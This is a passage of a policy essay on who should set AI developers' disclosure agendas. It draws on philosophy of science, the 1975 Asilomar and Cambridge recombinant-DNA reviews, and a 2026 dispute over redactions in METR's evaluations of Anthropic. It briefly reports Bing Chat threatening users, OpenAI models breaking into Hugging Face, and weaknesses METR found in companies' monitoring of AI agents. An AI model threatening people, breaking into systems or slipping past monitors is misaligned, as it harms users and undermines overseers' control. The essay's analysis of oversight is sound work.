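If all three are true, researchers who write the list alone will tend to replace other people's priorities with their own. Most of the support for the first two comes from philosophers of science, though they were writing about scientific research in general.

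Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgements even when they only report results. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner contrasted a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a poison with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. Wrongly judging the drug safe could kill people, so that judgement requires stronger evidence than one about the buckles.

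Rudner argued that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough even if they only state how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. To state a probability, a scientist must first accept that it is the right one, and that also requires judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed that this risk also arises earlier in a study. Douglas's main example was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who feared missing a danger more than raising a false alarm would have reason to count a borderline slide as cancer. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*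 (2009), Douglas added that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it, though values may help to decide how much evidence is enough.

Developers face the same kind of choice. Suppose a model gives useful answers to some questions about dangerous viruses and poor answers to others. The company must decide whether to report a dangerous ability, an uncertain result or nothing. A false alarm mostly harms the company, while a missed danger could harm everyone else. Knowledge of virology helps in interpreting the answers, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one harm against the other.

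In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher calls science *well ordered* when it pursues the questions that an ideal discussion would select. In this discussion, people representing the different outlooks in a society start with their own preferences, then revise them after learning from experts what research could achieve and hearing what the others need. Together they decide which outcomes they want most, and experts estimate which research is likely to produce them.

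Kitcher rejects letting scientists alone set the research agenda, because they may neglect what other people need. He also rejects a vote based on first impressions, because voters may overlook valuable research they have never heard of. Kitcher's ideal discussion would be impossible in practice, so a society only has to arrive at the agenda that discussion would have produced. A disclosure agenda resembles a research agenda because outsiders can hardly study what a developer conceals.

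### Bias in the evidence

Researchers' priorities also affect what evidence exists. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes several ways this happens, one of which is that companies disclose selectively. In 2023, Microsoft's AI web assistant, Bing Chat, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it.

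Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. They can train a model not to insult a group of people, for instance, but it is harder to detect the subtler associations the model makes with that group. Researchers' surroundings also influence what they look for. Casper and colleagues point out that Western debates about fairness often centre on race and gender, so researchers who know only those debates may neglect caste or language, which matter more in India.

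One source of evidence about AI researchers' values is a study by Birhane and colleagues of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019. The values in these papers overwhelmingly concerned performance, and far fewer concerned user rights or ethics. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an engineer may write about speed and accuracy in a paper and still care about fairness. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers directly, two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

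Company money is a further source of bias. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy did not list business ties held by five of its 17 authors. A later note stated that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Casper and colleagues are not neutral either, since they want governments to act before the evidence is complete. But their central point, which does not depend on their politics, is that a policymaker who considers only existing evidence also inherits the priorities of those who produced it.

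### Replies to the argument

Defenders of expert judgement can answer that unrepresentative people often serve the public well. Surgeons are richer and better educated than most of their patients, yet few patients would want a random group of adults to write the list of risks on a consent form. Defenders can also question whether researchers' values differ from the public's in ways that matter. The shared list of harms in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey supports this doubt, as does Moreira and colleagues' finding that people of the same sex or ethnicity need not share priorities.

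Researchers and the public probably differ in their attitudes to risk as well as in their beliefs about the facts. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' median forecasts of when AI systems might have feelings, yet 66 per cent of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems now, compared with 41 per cent of researchers. The public was also more likely to think such systems dangerous, which may explain some of that gap.

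The comparison with surgeons also leaves out the courts and licensing boards that can punish a surgeon for hiding a risk. By Kitcher's standard, researchers could write a well-ordered list on their own if an informed public would have chosen the same one. But they cannot find out what that public would choose by consulting only each other. The reply therefore shows that an unrepresentative group can write a good list, but not that the group has a right to decide.

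Another reply is that the public cannot ask about things it does not know exist. Hardly anyone outside the industry would have thought to ask how much of a company's research its unreleased models do. This partly undermines the premise that expertise gives no special authority. Researchers have a strong claim to propose items for the list, and the public seems willing to listen to them. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose opinion should count in judging whether an AI system has feelings, US adults rated technical researchers well above the general public.

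Being entitled to propose what developers should disclose does not entitle AI researchers to rank the proposals or reject other people's. In Kitcher's ideal discussion, experts inform the participants but do not choose for them. Researchers also have gaps in their knowledge. A nurse may know which errors in medical software are easiest to miss on a busy ward, and an AI researcher may never have thought to ask about them.

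The last reply is that people can correct a biased list by adding to it. If researchers forget children's safety, someone else can add it, and nobody has to decide whether it matters more than automated research. This challenges the premise that choosing what to disclose involves value judgements, because a list that leaves nothing out requires no choice. This reply works well for facts that are easy and harmless to publish, such as whether a company has a whistleblower policy.

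Letting people add to what developers report works less well for tests that take up staff for months, or for details that could help an attacker. People can also add only what they notice is missing. The public learned of Bing Chat's threats because Microsoft had released the product and users published what they saw. If Microsoft had kept the model for internal use, the public would have had no reason to ask for a report.

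## Gene-splicing research in the 1970s: scientists, lawyers and a citizens' board

In the early 1970s a few molecular biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. They were the first to suspect that this work could be dangerous, so they were the first to decide how to describe the danger to everyone else. Scientists discussed the danger at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered it a year later.

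### The 1974 call for a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. As Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), another biologist phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work after consulting colleagues. By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing much easier. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

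Berg picked six colleagues, who met with him for a day in April 1974. In July they publicly asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of American biomedical research, to develop guidelines, and proposed an international meeting of the scientists involved.

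### Who went to Asilomar

That meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg decided the final invitation list. According to Fredrickson, it named about 150 people, all among the elite of molecular biology and 60 of them from outside the United States. Four lawyers also came, one of them the husband of an organiser. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the conference was over, so the public read about the scientists' rules only after the scientists had agreed on them. The journalists could record the sessions for their own use but not broadcast the tapes.

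Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who was an expert on both bacterial genetics and biological weapons, was not at the Asilomar meeting. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) found no sign that Berg had considered inviting him. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter instead of a delegate. In it, the group called for public participation and said molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own.

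Accounts differ on whether the organisers kept the group out. Roger Dworkin, one of the lawyers, wrote that the organisers had invited their opponents, who chose to stay away. Jonathan King, a member of the group, thought it would have been "a set-up" to have a single left-winger among 150 participants. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, said later that most people read it and threw it away.

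The organisers also limited what the meeting covered. In the opening talk, David Baltimore of MIT called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One of the conference's working groups wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. The organisers left this out, and Berg offered a vaguer sentence about experiments too dangerous for any containment then available. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a secret weapons programme using the technique. A call for a treaty from Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme, but anyone who relied on the conference to learn about the risks would have heard about laboratory accidents and almost nothing about weapons.

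Altering human beings was not on the conference's agenda either. The campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends". Yet many people outside the field cared about the ends. The history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* cites a 1975 *New York Times* report that connected the research with altering people to ward off disease or "to create armies of obedient slaves". The scientists had no such plans, but they did not address the fear.

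### The lawyers' session

The official programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set aside a Monday afternoon slot and the last evening for law and public policy. Scientific talks and panels took up nearly all the rest. Dworkin, one of the four non-scientists, recalled in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that when someone raised a policy question earlier, the chair ignored it or postponed it to Wednesday night. Another of the four said in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that their task was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped and caused harm.

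Three lawyers spoke that evening, for 20 minutes each. Daniel Singer told the scientists that the risks and benefits of their work were social as well as scientific questions, and that the public, which was paying for the research, would have to have a say. Alexander Capron criticised the scientists for avoiding the policy issues they had come to settle. He thought some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on taking part. He later told Michigan Public (2025) that concern about danger had brought the participants together, but most were excited about doing the work.

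Dworkin told the scientists that they might be liable if their research injured someone, and that federal workplace safety law might apply to their laboratories. He mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor could end up with final authority over the rules. Dworkin wrote that lawyers would have found all this elementary, but that the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err on the side of regulating themselves too strictly if they wanted to keep outsiders from doing it.

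The organisers spent most of that night finishing the conference statement. On Thursday, several of them told Dworkin that the legal discussion had strongly influenced their thinking and the text. As one of the speakers, he had an interest in believing this, and he does not identify any passage that changed. In the same article, he complains that the organisers had left the lawyers until too late to have much impact.

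Fredrickson's account helps to reconcile these remarks. After the lawyers spoke, the scientists were more determined to present a united front, and the organisers realised that their statement had to be definitive. Much of the statement's content predated the lawyers' talks. The working groups had already proposed sorting experiments by hazard and matching each class with precautions, and on Tuesday Brenner had promoted biological containment, which meant putting spliced DNA only into carriers that could not survive outside the laboratory. The lawyers therefore probably made the scientists more willing to accept strict rules but contributed few of the rules themselves. Their message about the public had less effect, and the scientists took it mainly as a reason to finish their work before anyone else stepped in.

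Participants received the 2,500-word statement at 8.30 on Thursday morning and had to adopt it by noon. They proposed amendments faster than others could write them down, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group. Only four or five people voted against the statement, which ended the pause for most experiments and set safeguards for them. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

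### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for this research at containment level P3, the second strictest of four levels in the new NIH guidelines. Harvard's notice of a public meeting ran in the classified section of a local newspaper and did not mention recombinant DNA. According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), several Harvard biologists objected to the plan on safety grounds, and a weekly newspaper put their dispute on its cover in June. A secretary passed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who called hearings.

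The city council met before overflow audiences on 23 June and 7 July. It voted 5–4 for a three-month pause on experiments at levels P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and decided to set up a review board.

The city manager, James Sullivan, asked residents "from different walks of life" to serve and explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists. The issue had reached the council because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

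The city's health commissioner chaired the board. The other members included a physician specialising in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor and a nun who worked for a hospital. Scheffler also lists Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist aligned with Science for the People. The board had some medical knowledge and at least one member with known leanings, but nobody who did gene-splicing research. Sullivan had picked the members himself, so they were neither elected nor a representative sample of the city. Their standing came from the elected council, which had asked for the board and kept the final decision.

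Over four months the members met twice a week and heard arguments from both sides, much as a jury would (Cambridge Day). They took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports. They unanimously concluded that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions. Meselson and George Wald, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them.

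On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to put the board's recommendations into law. Even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added these main requirements to the federal ones:

- Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train all laboratory staff in safety.
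- Each institution's own biohazards committee had to include a technicians' representative and a community member with no ties to the institution.
- P3 experiments had to use biological containment as well, and laboratories had to test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to find out whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, for instance in their intestines.
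- They had to investigate any unusual illness among those workers and report it to the city's health commissioner.

The ordinance banned experiments that required stricter containment than this. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the commissioner could close their laboratory.

### What each group asked and added

At Asilomar the scientists asked which experiments might be dangerous and how to contain them. Only they could have answered those questions at the time, and the Cambridge board built on their work. Its members could hardly have invented a scale of containment or judged which strain of bacteria was weak enough to use safely.

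The board considered whether the research could harm people who lived or worked nearby. That led it to ask how anyone would find out if something had gone wrong, and several of its additions require disclosure. The conference had produced a document for specialists, which Philip Handler, the Academy's president, said was written "only to the cognoscenti in the field". The Cambridge rules sent information to a health official and a city committee, both with some power to act on it.

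People outside the group that had met at Asilomar also took an interest in technicians. In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others in laboratories, and drew attention to poor safety training and a lack of clean places to eat. These were ordinary complaints that senior scientists discussing hypothetical epidemics had little reason to think of, unlike technicians who handled the cultures every day.

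Including residents widened the agenda only in some respects. Sullivan's instructions had confined the board to public health, and the board called the philosophical issues of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". Weapons and the alteration of human beings therefore stayed outside both reviews. A board's instructions can limit what it discusses as much as the choice of its members can.

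### Arguments over Asilomar

Defenders of Asilomar can point out that the interim rules came only a little over seven months after the call for a pause, and that parts of the scientists' agreement were still in the NIH guidelines in 1990. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that reform-minded scientists at the time wanted open public discussion but thought scientists should take the lead in proposing policy, because they had the expertise to compare risks with benefits. Dworkin, despite his criticisms, credited the organisers with halting their own work and opening the meeting to the press when it would have been easier to keep quiet.

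The main fear, that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous germ, also faded. In 1977 a scientific conference at Falmouth concluded that this was not a serious hazard. The Cambridge rules were therefore probably stricter than safety required, and they hindered research. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade research that the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own P3 facility was ready. But nobody knew in 1976 that the fear would fade, and the board had to decide on the evidence it had.

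Critics object mainly to who made the decision. Dworkin argued that scientists who write their own rules cannot answer a charge of self-interest, even when the rules are good. He also thought the conference had reached consensus only because the dissenters were absent. In *Dealing With Experts*, Science for the People pointed out that careers in the field could depend on exploiting discoveries quickly, so scientists stood to gain from taking risks in a way that most working people did not. Some biologists said openly that they would accept danger for the sake of progress. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale told a room of scientists at a 1973 meeting that those who believed in their mission of controlling cancer should "accept some risk".

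The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived the argument. The historian Luis Campos, who led the planning of a new meeting at Asilomar, described three rival memories of the first one in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, and an elitist gathering that shut people out. Shobita Parthasarathy suggested in a *Science* editorial that the 1975 conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of people around the world, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). The anniversary essay *Taking responsibility* grants that self-regulation can protect scientists' freedom in the short run, but argues that it has eventually bred distrust. Bossu noted in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (2025) that the new meeting produced no joint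 statement.

The Boston area offers some evidence about trust. In 1981 a biotechnology company, the Genetics Institute, tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which borders Cambridge but had never held its own review. Two hundred residents came to discuss the plan, and an alderman asked the company's scientists how people in Somerville should feel about something that had frightened the experts five years earlier. The company abandoned the site and, after another dispute in Boston, moved to Cambridge in 1982. That year nobody came to a Cambridge hearing to oppose the expansion of Biogen, another biotechnology company.

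Scheffler found that Cambridge had attracted Biogen partly because "the battle" over regulation there had already ended. But the company also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and it promised the city jobs and taxes. The citizens' board may have made people more trusting, but it was not the only reason for the calm.

### Public funding and trade secrets

Academic biologists earn credit by publishing, so they have much less reason for secrecy than an AI company does. Even so, they sometimes kept work secret to stay ahead of rivals. By one account in Fredrickson's history, Stanley Cohen of Stanford made his collaborator Herbert Boyer promise not to mention their splicing work at the 1973 conference. Boyer told the audience anyway, and their alarm prompted the request to the National Academy of Sciences. An AI company employee who did the same might break a confidentiality agreement.

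The NIH could impose rules on universities because it paid for their research, but its guidelines did not bind private companies. Commercial work soon accounted for at least 95 per cent of the use of gene-splicing. Cities could still regulate companies that needed building permits and sewers. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees in Cambridge, though it persuaded the city not to reopen its permit every year.

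A board reviewing a frontier AI developer would have a harder task. The Cambridge board depended on Harvard and MIT to answer its questions, and a company with valuable secrets has more reason than a university to refuse. It is also less obvious who should appoint such a board. Cambridge residents had a special claim to be heard because they lived beside the laboratories, but an AI model can harm people who live far from the company that built it.

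## The 2026 dispute over what outside evaluators may publish

The closest equivalent to the Cambridge board at a frontier AI developer is an outside evaluator, a separate organisation that tests the developer's models or safety claims. Unlike the board, the evaluator works at the developer's invitation, and the developer usually has some say over what it publishes. In autumn 2026, AI companies, evaluators and eventually a committee of the British parliament disagreed about how much say developers should have.

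### September promises and October negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. His example was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the arrangement.

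Amodei also said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quoted both statements and reported that the two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to these people, both companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

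The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to a rival. They discussed having an employee watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who sees only one company will find it harder to tell whether its practices are unusual.

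Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say so when the cuts were large. Stan also mentions a contract stating that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without company consent. That would be a much stronger right than either company described, and METR did not have it at Anthropic a month later.

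These replies confirm part of what the unnamed sources said. They also suggest that "editorial control" is ambiguous, because a company can let an evaluator state any conclusion and still remove the facts that support it. Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can overlap with the facts that matter for judging a model's risk.

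### How embedded evaluation works

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. The process has five stages:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator. Anthropic asks for expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, but Anthropic is paying Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, according to a headline in The Next Web.
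2. The developer decides what the evaluator can see. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
3. The evaluator investigates and writes a draft, which the developer reads before publication. The two sides may exchange arguments and evidence at this stage. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage human work, both documents went through several revisions.
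4. The developer removes what it considers confidential.
5. The evaluator tells readers about the redactions, as far as its agreement allows. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on it.

METR has sometimes also judged the redactions. In the 2025 review, it found them justified on balance. In a later review of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the published reasons for removing it. Readers of such a review cannot see the missing text, but they learn what someone who has read it thinks of the decision to remove it.

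All of this depends on the developer's consent. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. An evaluator can threaten to leave or to complain publicly, which may work on a company that has promised openness, but it cannot force anyone to answer a question.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An important test of these terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, something many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 wanted companies to report.

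METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced broader access in October. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

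METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The conclusion may not apply to messier work, since much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

This estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

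The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Alternative choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic without AI's help would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

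METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

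On the same day, METR published a shorter document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued that risk report in August and also given METR a private version. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's risk report described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement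 was therefore accurate on that measure, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to the doubling threshold. An outsider could have discovered this only by reading both versions.

### Weighing a conclusion without its main evidence

The public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic is progressing faster, but it is consistent with anything from a slight speedup to a nearly threefold one. Readers can narrow that range to "about twice" only by trusting METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

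Accepting METR's estimate requires more trust than accepting a measurement would. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An equally honest and competent evaluator might have reached a different figure. The METR team was not unanimous, since Brinsa attributes the main estimate to most of the staff who worked on the assessment.

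METR's record is a reason to trust it, because it has published criticism that an evaluator wanting mainly to please Anthropic would hardly have published. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey on how staff used the models.

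Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions, but its agreement is weaker evidence because its interests are mixed. News of rapid progress can alarm regulators but also impress investors, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations before possible share offerings.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused a week later. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, attributed the refusal to commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers, and accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

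In a reply of 4 December with the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted a case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but said this did not rule out showing them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. This is a good answer to Anthropic's reason, because a committee does not build AI models and a confidential copy would help competitors only if it leaked. The committee had already identified the wider problem in November, when *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed independent verification of safety claims and statutory powers for model access among the gaps in regulation.

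### Cotra's case for public evidence

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to talk of auditing AI companies both because checkable claims are scarce and because an audit needs agreed standards. Accountants have agreed on rules for keeping a company's books, but nobody has settled how to measure the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, or what a company must do to keep that risk low enough. An evaluator therefore has to make difficult scientific judgements rather than simply report that a company has passed, and other scientists need the evidence to decide whether they agree.

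Cotra wants evaluators to spend less effort confirming companies' claims and more on producing new evidence. They would form hypotheses about a risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they could. Cotra calls this "evidence transparency" and expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them on their own models. They find it hard to share such details privately, for legal and social reasons.
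- Scientists outside the industry could help to write safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they would gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently.
- Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

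Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks careful readers of that report could interpret the incident about as well as METR could. The same is not true of the November assessment, because its readers lack most of the key evidence.

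Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is persuasive for certain details. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new weaknesses both times, according to METR's list of updates. Publishing a weakness before the company has fixed it could help an attacker, but there is usually less reason for secrecy after the fix.

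The commercial reason conflicts more directly with Cotra's argument, because Anthropic removed evidence to keep competitors from learning from it, which is what Cotra wants them to do. A compromise may be possible on safety methods, such as ways of monitoring AI agents. It is harder on automated research, because evidence of how AI speeds up a company's work may also show competitors how to speed up theirs.

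Anthropic can also defend these redactions on safety grounds, since helping every competitor move faster could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But a company would make many of the same cuts to protect its profits, so outsiders cannot tell which motive explains a particular redaction. METR or a committee with confidential access could at least check whether the missing passage would have helped a competitor.

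### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes to make almost all AI research public. Under "total research transparency", anyone could see nearly everything a company's researchers see, including code, documentation, experiments and training runs. Outsiders could also rent computing power in the same data centres to run their own experiments. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would remain secret, as would customer data and much of the training data. The proposal is part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly.

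With total transparency, evaluators would no longer have to guess in advance which facts will matter. For an earlier study, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and each question needed an obvious connection to the risk that AI systems might act against their developers' intentions. METR therefore could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed a problem METR had not thought of. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers.

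Supporters also expect companies to race less if they cannot keep new methods to themselves. And a company would find it much harder to give a model a secret loyalty to its makers before selling it to a government.

The main security objection is that secret projects could copy the published methods. The AI Futures Project takes this seriously. It estimates, very roughly, that 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak under its proposal, compared with 47 per cent if auditors inside a guarded site published redacted reports, and 14 per cent if researchers and auditors could not leave the site or send information out. It still prefers openness because it worries more about badly designed regulation than about secret projects. It would also have governments limit how many new methods companies develop.

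That preference makes sense only if an international agreement is in force. Without one, publication would give the methods to every company or country with enough computing power, including those that did not intend to slow down. A single company that opened its research today would lose its lead and probably speed up its competitors. The proposal is therefore a weak answer to Anthropic's objection under present conditions.

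Keeping the weights secret would only partly meet the misuse objection. It would stop people from running the most capable models without safeguards, but published code could still help someone train a weaker model for a harmful purpose, and research on safeguards could show how to get around them. The more of this material the authorities withheld, the more they would have to decide what the public may see.

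Even if the records contained nothing dangerous, people would still have to choose what the public learns. To prevent anyone from smuggling out the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving the research centres to about one megabyte per second and auction the capacity. Everyone could read what the winning bidders requested, but those bidders would decide what came out first. A hospital could do little with millions of lines of training code, so it would still need someone to find and explain the relevant facts. The company, however, could no longer stop others from writing a different explanation.

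### Whether evaluators widen the agenda

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards of financial auditing. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger.

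These ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and its criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports count against the charge that it is lenient with friends. The ties probably influence its choice of questions more than its findings. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments for work on autonomous abilities, AI systems that improve themselves, monitoring, risk assessments and incidents, and its publications cover much the same subjects. Company researchers who speak publicly share many of these concerns. METR's list of updates contains nothing specifically about children's safety, consent for training data or errors in medical software.

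METR has reason to specialise, since few organisations can investigate these risks. But it also helps set the agenda for what companies disclose. In June 2025, more than a year before it assessed automated research at Anthropic, it published its views on what companies should share about the risks of frontier models. Its work has mostly added detail to an agenda it shares with company researchers, by providing measurements and exposing a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately.

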